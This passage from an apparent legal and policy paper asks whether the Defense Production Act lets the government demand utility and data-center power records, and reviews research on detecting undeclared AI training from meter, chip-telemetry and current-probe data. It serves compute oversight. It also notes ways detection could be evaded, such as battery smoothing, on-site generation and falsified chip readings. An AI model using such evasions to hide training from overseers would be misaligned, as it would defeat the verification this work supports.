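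These BIS surveys are better precedent for asking a data-center operator about its own power supply than for asking a utility about a customer. A 3D-printing company answers questions about its own machines and suppliers, but a utility would be handing over records of a customer's activity, although it created those records itself and uses them for billing. The words "any person" still cover both situations.

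### What lawyers have argued

Among lawyers who have written about the act and AI, Alan Rozenshtein offers the strongest support for broad coverage. His *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) argues that Biden's reporting requirements make it harder for a company to claim that the act does not reach AI at all. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, republished the essay from Lawfare, but republication alone does not make it the institute's position.

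Rozenshtein was writing about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's February 2026 threat to use the act to make Anthropic supply its AI model Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and called that an "enormous escalation" from asking for information under Title VII. He also warned that bringing AI within the act does not make every demand lawful.

His main doubt about Title I helps the case for a survey. He relies on James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, who argued that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted companies to accept orders for products they do not normally supply. Section 705 is much more explicit about information, so a demand for meter readings would not depend on the kind of vague wording that worried Baker.

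Neither Rozenshtein nor Morrison Foerster discusses utilities, and Morrison Foerster left open whether the act supported Biden's reporting requirements. The argument for extending Section 705 to electricity records therefore relies on the statute and BIS's practice rather than on a lawyer's published opinion.

### Whether a court would enforce the request

Courts give agencies a lot of room to demand business records. The Supreme Court set the precedent in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), in which newspaper publishers resisted subpoenas for wage and hour records, arguing that the government first had to prove the wage law covered them. The Court disagreed, because investigations are often meant to find that out. It required only that Congress have authorized the inquiry, that the records be relevant, and that the request not be excessive.

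*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), decided seven months before Congress passed the Defense Production Act, involved a demand closer to a survey because it required written reports. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were obeying an earlier court order. The Court upheld the demand and stated the test that judges still use: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. It added that an agency enforcing the law may check that companies are behaving properly even if its request is prompted by "nothing more than official curiosity."

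Both cases involved agencies checking whether companies had obeyed the law, while an industrial base survey normally involves no accusation. But in 1978 a federal appeals court in Washington applied the same approach to economic research when it enforced the Federal Trade Commission's orders requiring several hundred large manufacturers to report financial data for each line of business. An agency with clear authority to carry out a study can therefore compel answers without suspecting a violation.

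Suppose BIS asked for twelve months of hourly load at a list of named data centers. The request would easily be definite enough, since it would specify the sites, the dates and the interval. A year of hourly readings is 8,760 numbers per site, so 500 sites would produce about 4.4 million numbers, a small amount of data for a company that already stores them. The burden would be much greater for a company that had to install meters first, and BIS would be wise to let such a company give estimates.

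The relevance of the data would depend on the survey's stated purpose. If BIS wanted to know whether the grid can support more computing for defense, annual totals would not be enough. A site that uses 438,000 megawatt-hours in a year averages 50 megawatts, but it might draw 50 megawatts all the time, or 100 megawatts half the time and almost nothing the rest. The utility needs twice the capacity to serve the second pattern. Hourly readings would show which pattern a site follows, and a full year of them would cover both summer and winter, when demand on the grid tends to peak.

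The names of the sites would be relevant because Congress declared in the act that it is US policy to encourage the "geographic dispersal" of industrial facilities, so that an enemy could not destroy too much of an industry by attacking one area. Data centers are heavily concentrated in places such as northern Virginia, and national or state totals would not show how much computing depends on a few neighboring sites.

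A court would probably enforce a request of this kind if it accepted that the study had a genuine defense purpose, which is the main point opponents dispute. The government would also have to meet the no-adequate-data condition. It would find it harder to defend a request for every customer record a utility holds, or for readings at much shorter intervals than the study needs.

### City-owned utilities

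A survey that left out city-owned utilities would miss some important data centers. Memphis's municipal utility serves the Colossus data center built by Elon Musk's AI company, and the city-owned electric utility in Santa Clara, California, supplies dozens of data centers. The statute clearly covers these utilities, but they could object that the Constitution forbids the federal government from commandeering state or local governments, or forcing them to carry out a federal program.

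Their best precedent is *Printz v. United States* (1997). Congress had required local law enforcement officers to run background checks on people buying handguns, and the Supreme Court struck the requirement down. But the majority distinguished that requirement from laws that only make state or local governments provide information to federal agencies, as a survey would, and it did not decide whether such laws are valid.

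Later cases are better for the government. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court unanimously upheld a federal law restricting how states disclose drivers' personal information, partly because the law regulated states as owners of databases and did not make them regulate their own citizens. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court explained that the rule against commandeering does not apply when Congress regulates an activity that both states and private companies carry on, and treats them alike. Selling electricity is such an activity, and a city-owned utility that received the same questionnaire as investor-owned utilities would be answering as a seller of power.

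The government could weaken this position by asking a city-owned utility for too much. If it told the utility to inspect data centers, question tenants about their computers or follow up with companies that had not replied, the utility would be doing federal investigators' work, and the case would look much more like *Printz*. A survey should therefore ask the utility only for the load records it keeps as a supplier. Any questions about what happens inside the building should go to the data-center operator.

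## The case that the act does not reach this far

Opponents of an electricity survey could accept that "any person" includes a utility and still object to the survey's purpose. Section 705 is meant for "the enforcement or the administration" of the act, so they could argue that every question must help the government do something the act allows.

Mehra (2025) makes this argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that the words "in his discretion" give the President a lot of freedom over what to ask, but only to serve the act's main purpose of ensuring that goods and services critical to defense are available. The original title of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) supports this reading. In it, Congress listed the powers it was granting, from priorities to wage controls,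 and explained that these would "facilitate the production of goods and services necessary for the national security".

BIS accepts some version of the limit. Its survey regulation, published in the Federal Register in 2015, requires staff to confirm that a survey's scope and purpose are consistent with BIS's authority under the act before sending the survey. The disagreement is over how closely a survey must be connected to that authority.

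Mehra wants a fairly close connection, and borrows the test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). There, a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed President Bill Clinton's order against government contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. Clinton had relied on a broadly worded procurement law, and Mehra reads the decision as requiring a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the law behind it. The decision supports Mehra's test less than he suggests, because the court struck down the order for conflicting with federal labor law. But some test of this kind seems right for Section 705, since otherwise the words "enforcement" and "administration" would limit nothing.

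Under Mehra's test, an order about AI would need a concrete connection to defense capabilities, a specific threat and a tangible defense need. The possibility that the information will be useful would not be enough.

### Three uses for the same readings

The purpose limit matters because the government could want the same hourly readings for different reasons. It might want to know whether the grid can supply the computing that national defense depends on, to check AI developers' reports about their clusters, or to find large undeclared training runs. The law would treat these purposes differently even if the readings were good enough for all three.

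A study of the grid fits the act's text best, because the act expressly allows industry studies and the results could guide Title III spending. It would probably satisfy Mehra, who reads the act's term "energy production" to include secure energy supplies for essential defense efforts. Mehra also objects that AI is not in short supply, but Trump has formally found that the country's grid infrastructure is constrained.

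Opponents could still object that the study covers too many data centers. Most data centers mainly serve ordinary businesses and consumers, and Mehra argues that the act does not cover a shortage confined to one region or industry unless it has wider consequences for national defense. BIS might then be able to ask about data centers that run military systems or could take over such work, but not about every commercial one. The government could answer that it cannot tell how much power is left for defense without knowing what everyone else uses. That is a good reason to include the largest commercial sites, but not small ones.

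Using electricity data to check developers' reports is harder to justify at the moment. If BIS had lawfully asked a company about its clusters, verifying the answer would be a form of enforcement. For example, if the company reported 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at one site, the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts at full load, at 700 watts each. Meter readings that never exceeded 10 megawatts would give BIS a reason to ask again.

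But the government has little left to check except the answers to the 2024 survey, which are now nearly three years old. It would first need a new survey of AI developers, with its own defense purpose. If a court rejected that survey, the demand for electricity data to verify the answers would fail too.

Looking for undeclared training runs is the weakest purpose. The act does not forbid training a model or require permission to do so, so an undeclared run breaks no rule unless a valid regulation requires companies to declare it. BIS could try to issue such a regulation under Section 705 and then demand meter readings to enforce it. Opponents would call this circular, because the government would be using its survey power first to create a duty and then to search for violations of it, without connecting either step to anything else in the act.

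The government's best reply is that Title I lets the President allocate facilities for defense, and officials cannot allocate computing clusters they don't know about. This would be a decent reason for a census of clusters but a much less convincing one for a search for secret training, because officials would then be looking for dangerous activity rather than computers the military could use.

The government would also take a legal risk if it described a search for training runs as a grid study. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court agreed that the Commerce Secretary had the power to ask about citizenship on the census, but rejected his explanation for asking as contrived. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, the Court said that courts should not enforce a summons issued for an improper purpose. If internal emails showed that BIS mainly wanted to find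 hidden training runs, a judge could refuse to enforce a survey that would have been lawful as a real study of the grid.

### What critics said about the 2023 order

Critics of the 2023 order were arguing about AI developers, not electricity data, and some of their objections apply to utilities better than others do.

The most common complaint was that a law about production cannot be used to require reporting. According to the Utah Attorney General, twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Department in February 2024, arguing that the act lets the President order materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology. At a congressional hearing the next month, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Nancy Mace called this use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". Gerald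 Connolly, the senior Democrat on the panel, defended the order's policy in his opening statement but did not discuss the act.

This complaint is too broad, because Congress gave the President a separate power to ask questions even though asking questions never produces anything. The attorneys general had a stronger objection to any requirement that companies test their models, since Section 705 contains no power to order tests. Jennifer Huddleston objected similarly in the Cato Institute's *White House Overreach AI*, describing the order as making companies submit to government-run red-teaming. But Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report test results and did not expressly order them to run tests.

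Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that the government normally uses Section 705 surveys to decide where to spend Title III money on expanding production, and that the 2023 order expanded nothing. BIS addressed this point six months later in a proposed rule in the Federal Register, where it said the reports would help the government decide whether it needed to stimulate the development of AI models or invest in the defense industry. Chilson's objection would be harder to make against a grid survey, because Trump has already told the Department of Energy to support grid equipment under Title III.

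Chilson also argued, as Mace did at the hearing, that the act is an emergency power and that there was no emergency. The act's text contradicts this argument. Its statement of policy, which Mehra quotes, covers "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", and Section 705 does not require the President to declare anything before asking questions.

Other critics doubted that AI had much to do with defense. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes, pointed to an unclaimed $5 million prize for an AI that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. NTU thought this was a long way from designing weapons. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which weakens this argument more than it weakens NTU's fear of a "backdoor licensing regime". The group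 also conceded that energy security is "definitely related to national security", which supporters of an electricity survey could cite.

One critic in Congress assumed that the act reaches quite far. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, found it inconsistent that Biden used the act to get information about AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

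When BIS asked for comments on the proposed reporting rule, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the rule an abuse of the act and asked BIS to withdraw it. Business groups asked for changes. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) supported BIS's aim and wanted reports once or twice a year, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, accepted that BIS had relevant expertise but objected to the burden of quarterly reporting. These responses suggest that the business groups saw the rule as something to negotiate over, though a group that asks for fewer reports has not conceded that BIS may demand any.

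BIS presented the rule as a continuation of what it had always done. Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* quotes Alan Estevez, who then ran the agency, as saying that the rule would build on BIS's "long history" of defense industry surveys.

There is no public sign that anyone sued over the 2024 survey, and Trump's revocation of the order removed most of the reason to sue. No court appears to have interpreted the 2003 sentence on industry studies either, so the reading that would support an electricity survey is untested.

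### What courts allowed in the 1950s

Courts ruled on Section 705 during the Korean War, when the Office of Price Stabilization used it to enforce price ceilings. In March 1952, the office's agents spent about ten days going through a Seattle car dealer's records. The dealer refused to let them microfilm anything, so they subpoenaed documents on every new car it had sold since December 1950.

The dealer lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953). The court held that the government did not need probable cause to believe that the dealer had broken the law. It also held that the government could define its investigation broadly, because the price rules were so complicated that nobody could predict how a dealer might evade them. The court added that Section 705 gives officials discretion over "the means of investigation as well as the subjects of investigation".

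The court still asked what the records were for. The dealer objected in particular to handing over its repair orders and its records of the cost of preparing new cars for delivery. The court allowed the demand because one price regulation appeared to ban charging for preparation that was never done, and these records could reveal such charges. A judge reviewing an electricity survey could similarly ask which decision under the act the hourly readings would inform.

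In *Wockner v. United States* (1954), the Ninth Circuit enforced an inspection order against another Seattle dealer. A federal district judge in western New York had already rejected a burlap-bag company's claim that Section 705 allowed unreasonable searches (*In re Bleichfeld Bag & Burlap Co*, 1952). The judge also accepted an official's assurance that no other agency had the data. The company argued that the government could get the information from others in the trade, but the judge found that only the company had a complete record of its own sales.

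These decisions help the government answer a likely objection from utilities that load records are about someone else's business. The car dealers' files were full of customer information, including purchase orders and financing, and the court allowed the government to inspect them as records of the dealers' sales. A utility's load records are also records of its sales.

But in each of these cases, the government was checking whether a company had obeyed a price rule issued under the act. Those price controls ended long ago, and no current rule under the act limits how much power a data center may use or what it may use the power for. The old cases would support a check on AI developers' reports if the government first created a valid duty to report. They have little bearing on a study of the grid, because Congress added the sentence on industry studies half a century later.

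In *Allen v. Grand Central Aircraft Co.* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed officials to pursue violations of expired wage controls under the act, as long as the violations took place while the controls were in force. By analogy, BIS might still be able to pursue a company for withholding answers to the 2024 survey. But it could not treat a training run in 2026 as undeclared, because nobody had a duty to declare it.

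### A study or a standing duty

Chilson also objected that the 2023 order imposed "ongoing" duties with no set end. BIS's proposed rule did the same, requiring quarterly notices as part of what BIS called "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry". Chilson considered this regulation rather than a study, which normally ends once its question has been answered.

The text of Section 705 does not settle the matter. It lets the President require "reports" and the keeping of records, and record-keeping is a continuing duty. During the Korean War, sellers had to keep price records for as long as price controls lasted. Some also had to file reports, until Congress excused those who certified that their prices were below the ceiling. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Wockner* that Congress had relieved these sellers of filing reports but left the government's power to investigate unchanged. Continuing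 reports were therefore a familiar part of the act in its early years.

Opponents can reply persuasively that those reports supported price controls, which were themselves a form of continuing regulation. The 2003 sentence only confirms a power to obtain information "in order to perform industry studies", so if BIS relies on it, BIS should be able to name the study that requires the information.

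The requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance also fits poorly with a permanent duty. In *Westside Ford*, the Ninth Circuit thought Congress had added it to prevent "aimless investigations" by making a responsible official state each inquiry's aim and extent. BIS's proposed rule left the list of questions open, so it is hard to see how an official could have defined the questions' scope beforehand.

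The frequency of reporting probably matters less than what the government does with the answers. Federal agencies collect monthly statistics from thousands of companies without regulating them. In a survey on drug ingredients, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that their individual answers would not affect their eligibility for government funding, and that it would use their forecasts only for aggregate statistics, as is normal for a study. But if an unusual answer led officials to inspect a company or stop its work, the survey would be part of a system of supervision, which the government would need some other power in the act to justify.

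A single request for last year's hourly readings would easily count as a study. The government could probably repeat it in later years if it defined the scope and purpose each time. But a permanent live feed from every large data center, which officials watched for suspicious loads, would be very hard to describe as a study of industry.

### How courts now read broad powers

Before 2024, a court that found Section 705 ambiguous might have accepted any reasonable interpretation by BIS. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The government in that case wanted herring fishermen to pay for the federal observers who collected data on their boats. The fishermen argued that Congress had let the government place observers on board but not charge them for it. A data-center operator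 might make the same argument if BIS ordered it to buy new meters.

Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide, without deferring to BIS, whether data centers belong to the industrial base and whether looking for training runs counts as administering the act. But the Court also recognized that Congress can give an agency discretion within limits, often with words such as "appropriate". Section 705 uses that word and adds "in his discretion". Once a judge had accepted the survey's purpose, the government would probably have fairly wide discretion over details such as how many sites to question and whether to ask for hourly or daily readings.

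Opponents could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming an extraordinary power of great economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used clause to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

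Mehra thinks a court might apply the doctrine to AI reporting because compliance could be expensive and AI is politically contentious. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. But Mehra doesn't estimate the cost. BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on compliance, which is $1 million at $200 an hour. Even if the true cost were 100 times higher, it would be $100 million, far below the billions of dollars at stake in the leading cases.

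The Supreme Court's most recent major ruling on emergency powers is *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 20, 2026). Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. The Court held, six to three, that the power to regulate imports does not include imposing tariffs. Rozenshtein describes the ruling as an application of the major questions doctrine, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough.

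On either approach, the ruling does little to help a company resist a questionnaire. The President lost because Congress had not given him the power he was using, whereas Section 705 expressly covers reports, records and inspections. Answering a survey also costs a company far less than paying a tariff, and does not require it to change how it does business.

Rozenshtein made a similar distinction in discussing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He thought the major questions doctrine could help the company resist an order to supply a product it did not already offer. A court has less reason to be suspicious of an order that only requires a company to answer questions.

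The tariff ruling could still matter if the government used electricity data to look for undeclared training runs. Opponents would argue that Congress has never given the President the power to decide who may train a powerful AI model, and that constant monitoring of data centers would let him take that power without asking Congress for it. A court might take this argument seriously, because the government would presumably want to act on what it found. The argument would be much weaker if BIS wanted a year of readings to decide where the grid needs more transformers.

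## Which electricity records each company holds and what they show

Hourly readings from a utility might be enough to study the grid, but they would be almost useless for finding a training run. Readings that could reveal training have to be taken much more often, and most of them belong to the companies inside the data center. The purpose of a survey therefore affects which companies the government has to question.

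### From the grid connection to the chip

Power enters a data center through a medium-voltage utility connection and passes through transformers, switchgear and backup batteries to rooms of computer racks, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026). The computers can use up to 90% of the site's power, and cooling uses much of the rest.

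The utility meters electricity where the data center connects to the grid and keeps the readings for billing. A bill shows the month's total use and usually the highest demand. The underlying interval data typically show use every 15 minutes or every hour. The account identifies the utility's customer, which in a colocation building is usually the landlord.

Some utilities also watch for instability with much faster sensors on their networks, which typically take 30 or more readings a second. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra and Delaree, 2026) uses such readings from Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, at a site where a customer was training AI. Mishra and Delaree's earlier work covered more than a year of data from an AI training site. So a utility can hold readings frequent enough to show training, though it won't have them for every customer.

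Inside the building, the data-center operator has its own meters. A colocation provider often sub-meters each tenant's circuits to bill for power, so its records are the first in the chain to connect a load to a named tenant. But Vercellino and colleagues note that colocation sites often have limited visibility into the power used by individual racks and servers.

The most detailed records come from the computers themselves. Nvidia's chips report their power use, temperature and memory use to software that the machines' owner can run. Vercellino and colleagues recorded power this way every tenth of a second. A tenant in a colocation building would hold these readings, and the cloud company could collect them in a cloud data center.

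| Record | Who normally holds it | Time between readings | Does it identify a tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility bill | Utility and its customer | A month | Only if the tenant has its own account |
| Interval data | Utility | 15 minutes to an hour | Only if the tenant has its own account |
| Fast grid sensors | Utility or grid operator | A fraction of a second | Only if the tenant has the whole site |
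| Building meters | Data-center operator | Seconds to minutes | Only if the tenant has the whole building |
| Tenant sub-meters | Colocation provider | Varies | Yes |
| Server readings | Owner of the computers | A second or less | Yes |

### What a utility cannot see

A utility usually can't tell how the tenants of a building divide its power. If four tenants share a 60 MW building, the utility's readings look the same whether each uses 15 MW or one of them uses nearly all of it. The colocation provider would have to supply each tenant's share.

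On-site generation leaves a bigger gap in the utility's records. A site that uses 140 MW but gets 100 MW from its own gas turbines takes only 40 MW through the utility's meter. Some sites may not need the utility at all. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a way to build AI training sites that can run separately from the grid. Data centers also sign exclusive contracts with power producers so they can open without waiting for an ordinary grid connection, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). The local utility might then have no useful record, and the survey would have to go to the producer or the data-center operator.

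These gaps are a good reason to question data-center operators even if the government mainly wants to know about the grid. In a survey, the government could ask the utility how much power it delivered, and ask the operator how much its generators produced and what share each tenant used. It could then check whether the two sets of figures agree.

### Does a colocation provider possess its tenant's cluster?

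The 2023 order applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large enough computing cluster. BIS's proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register, applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Neither document defined possession. A client memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss lists the proposed rule's definitions, and none of them covers data-center operators or utilities.

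The best argument for including colocation providers is that someone can possess a thing without owning it. A warehouse possesses the goods its customers leave there. A colocation provider similarly keeps its tenants' machines in a building it guards, and it may have keys to the rooms. Its staff sometimes repair or restart the machines on request.

But a colocation tenant normally keeps control of its computers. The tenant is more like someone renting an office than someone leaving furniture in storage, and people wouldn't ordinarily say that an office landlord possesses a tenant's laptops. The rule's purpose also favors reading "possess" to exclude the landlord. BIS wanted to find companies with the hardware "necessary to develop" powerful models, and a landlord can't develop a model on machines it has no right to use. The order also required anyone reporting a cluster to give its total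 computing power, which a landlord may not know.

Further evidence comes from BIS's estimate that the rule would reach at most 15 companies, all of them technology companies. BIS chose a broad industry category that might include colocation, "Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services", but used it only to work out whether the rule would affect small businesses.

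Neither CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) nor SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024) asked whether a landlord possesses a tenant's cluster, but both asked what a company had to report about a cluster that was already running. This was unclear because the proposed rule's phrase "coming into possession" describes an event, while the order's word "possess" describes a continuing state. Even if a colocation provider did possess its tenants' machines, the proposed rule might have covered only those that arrived after it took effect.

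Law firms that explained the proposed rule to clients also overlooked data-center landlords, which provide only space and power. Steptoe pointed out that the rule didn't mention subsidiaries of US companies, but did not discuss landlords. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) described the rule as covering AI developers and "computing providers", a term that fits a cloud company much better than a landlord.

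A cloud company is a much easier case than a colocation operator because it owns and controls the machines on which its customers run software. BIS recognized this division of control in its separate 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal covered products where the customer controls the operating system and applications but not the underlying hardware. In colocation, the customer controls the hardware as well.

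BIS would therefore need a new definition to cover colocation providers reliably, and it would certainly need one to cover utilities. It could write that definition without new legislation, because Section 705 already covers "any person". BIS could address the survey to companies that supply power, or space with power, to data centers above a certain size. It would have to set that size in megawatts, because landlords and utilities measure electricity rather than computing.

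### Converting the computing threshold to megawatts

A cluster at the proposed rule's threshold would need about 100,000 H100 chips, counting operations with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training.

Vercellino and colleagues cite a manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW for a server with H100 chips. These servers commonly hold eight chips, which works out to 1.275 kW per chip. If the servers use 90% of the site's power, the site needs about 1.42 kW per chip, or roughly 142 MW for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

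The real figure could be somewhat lower or higher. In one test that Vercellino and colleagues cite, an H100 server peaked at 8.4 kW, which would reduce the total to about 117 MW. At a less efficient site, where the computers used 75% of the power, the total based on the rated figure would be 170 MW.

How BIS counts operations makes a larger difference, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives peak speeds for Nvidia's older A100 of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones. The H100's speed also doubles with 8-bit numbers, so counting 8-bit operations halves the cluster to 50,000 chips and 71 MW. The proposed rule counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision, and CCIA and SIIA asked BIS for a more consistent way to measure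 computing.

Newer chips change the answer even more. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a 2026 rack with 72 chips, draws 190 to 230 kW, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Nvidia rates each chip at about 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 35 × 10^15 for training with 4-bit numbers. The table again assumes that the computers use 90% of the site's power.

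| Chip and number format | Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second | Site power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 100,000 | 142 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,000 | 71 MW |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 25,000 | 73–89 MW |
| Vera Rubin, 4-bit | About 2,900 | 8–10 MW |

The same legal threshold could therefore correspond to 142 MW or to less than a tenth of that. A survey limited to sites above 140 MW would miss a Vera Rubin cluster with the same computing power as the H100 cluster, while a 10 MW cutoff would include many data centers that do no AI training. For a grid study, BIS would do better to set the cutoff at the size where a data center noticeably affects the local power supply, instead of using the computing threshold.

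The energy used by a training run can also be estimated. This estimate assumes that the H100 cluster runs at 40% of its theoretical speed; Meta reported between 38% and 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. The cluster would then perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for a model, in 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the site drew its full 142 MW throughout, the run would use about 98,000 MWh. The Vera Rubin cluster, using 16-bit numbers at the same 40%, would also take 29 days but use between 51,000 and 62,000 MWh.

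### What monthly and hourly readings can show

A monthly total can rule out some training runs. A site that used 20,000 MWh in a month averaged about 28 MW, so it couldn't have completed the H100 run above in that month if all its power came through the meter. But it could have done part of a longer run, or used more efficient chips. Even a total of 98,000 MWh wouldn't prove that anyone trained a model, because answering users' questions (inference) or ordinary cloud computing could use just as much.

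Estimating computing from total energy is difficult even when the chip is known. Kimpson and colleagues measured A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared work perfect meter readings might not rule out. In the worst case, that amount was 1.16 times the most work the machine could do in the declared number format over the whole period. The amount was much smaller when they assumed an inspector knew more about the declared work and how the chips ran it, but a utility wouldn't know this.

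Hourly readings can also show when a new cluster started up, how quickly it grew and whether it shut down. They are much less useful for telling training from inference. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, training looks like a large, fairly steady industrial load in hourly data because thousands of chips run near full power for days or months.

Inference can look much like training in hourly electricity records. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) used simulated daily profiles in which inference varied more than training, yet the average inference load was still 92.28% of its peak. One simulated day isn't strong evidence about real data centers, but it shows why a flat hourly load would be a poor reason to accuse a company of training.

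### What faster readings can show

Training is easier to recognize when readings are less than a second apart. The chips compute together, then use less power while they exchange results, so the site's demand rises and falls about once a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that inference may cause smaller swings because fewer servers work in step.

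Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a whole-site meter could detect this rhythm. They simulated five-minute recordings of data centers, some with a large training run and some with inference in its place, and wrote a program that tracked the rhythm as it sped up or slowed down. The program detected at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without one.

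At that false-alarm rate, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. A second test that combined the results over a whole day produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The method required at least two meter readings a second, each averaging power over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second and was no better than chance with one every two seconds. A utility's hourly data would be far too coarse for this method.

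The program still found training in every recording when the main run made up as little as 20% of the load. This suggests that meter data from a colocation building could reveal training by one of several tenants, though it wouldn't show which one.

The study's main weakness is that all its power data were simulated. The training data came from a model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), whose values are based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference part themselves and didn't check it against real traces. The program also detects a rhythm that isn't unique to training. Large batches of inference and a chip's own power controls can produce a similar one. Batteries that smooth the load could hide the rhythm from the utility, and operators have legitimate reasons to install them. *Source Side Mitigation of AI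 Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026), for example, recommends smoothing to protect the grid. An operator could also deliberately make training harder to detect, though doing so would usually have drawbacks.

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that Dominion's yearlong record from a real site showed a training cycle about every two and a half seconds, which engineers at first mistook for a stability problem. A utility's sensors can therefore pick up the rhythm, at least sometimes. Dominion also recorded a faster oscillation that lasted about two hours and turned out to come from a data center's backup power equipment. An official with only the readings might have trouble telling what caused either pattern.

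### Measurements closer to the chip

The results from real hardware are better, but these measurements require access to the machines. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected the chips' own readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other runs as training. It could work with less frequent readings than the site meter's because it had nine kinds of measurement, including memory use and temperature, and separate data for each chip.

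A cloud company could use this method on its customers, since it controls the hardware. The method would be less reliable if the government had to trust readings from the company it was investigating, because a company that controls both the chips and their software could falsify the readings.

An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models that were new to their software.

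In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a probe on one H200, but trained the software only on the declared work. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for every chip, a 100,000-chip cluster would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to combine the results or monitor only a sample. The method also requires a complete and honest initial recording of the declared work.

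A utility's meter can't capture the same detail. A chip can change its power use within microseconds, but its power supply smooths these changes, and *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* puts the fastest change for a whole site at roughly 50 milliseconds. To get that detail, the government would have to install probes inside the data center. Section 705 allows inspections of premises and property, but keeping government sensors on private machines for months would be a much more aggressive use of it than requesting existing records.

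### Whether fast readings would be relevant to a grid study

Opponents could use this research to argue that a request for fast readings reveals a search for training runs. That suspicion would be reasonable, but the same readings can also matter for grid reliability. Dominion's engineers took the training cycle for a stability problem because large, repeated swings in demand can cause one. Vercellino and colleagues describe another risk. After a power-line fault in Virginia in 2024, data centers dropped 1.5 GW of load within 82 seconds, and hourly readings would show little of what happened.

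The government could therefore justify a request for fast readings if it covered only the hours around known disturbances. A request for a full year would be harder to defend. Two readings a second add up to about 63 million per site, compared with 8,760 hourly readings, and many companies would have to install new meters or storage to provide the faster data.

### What meters would add to a company's own report

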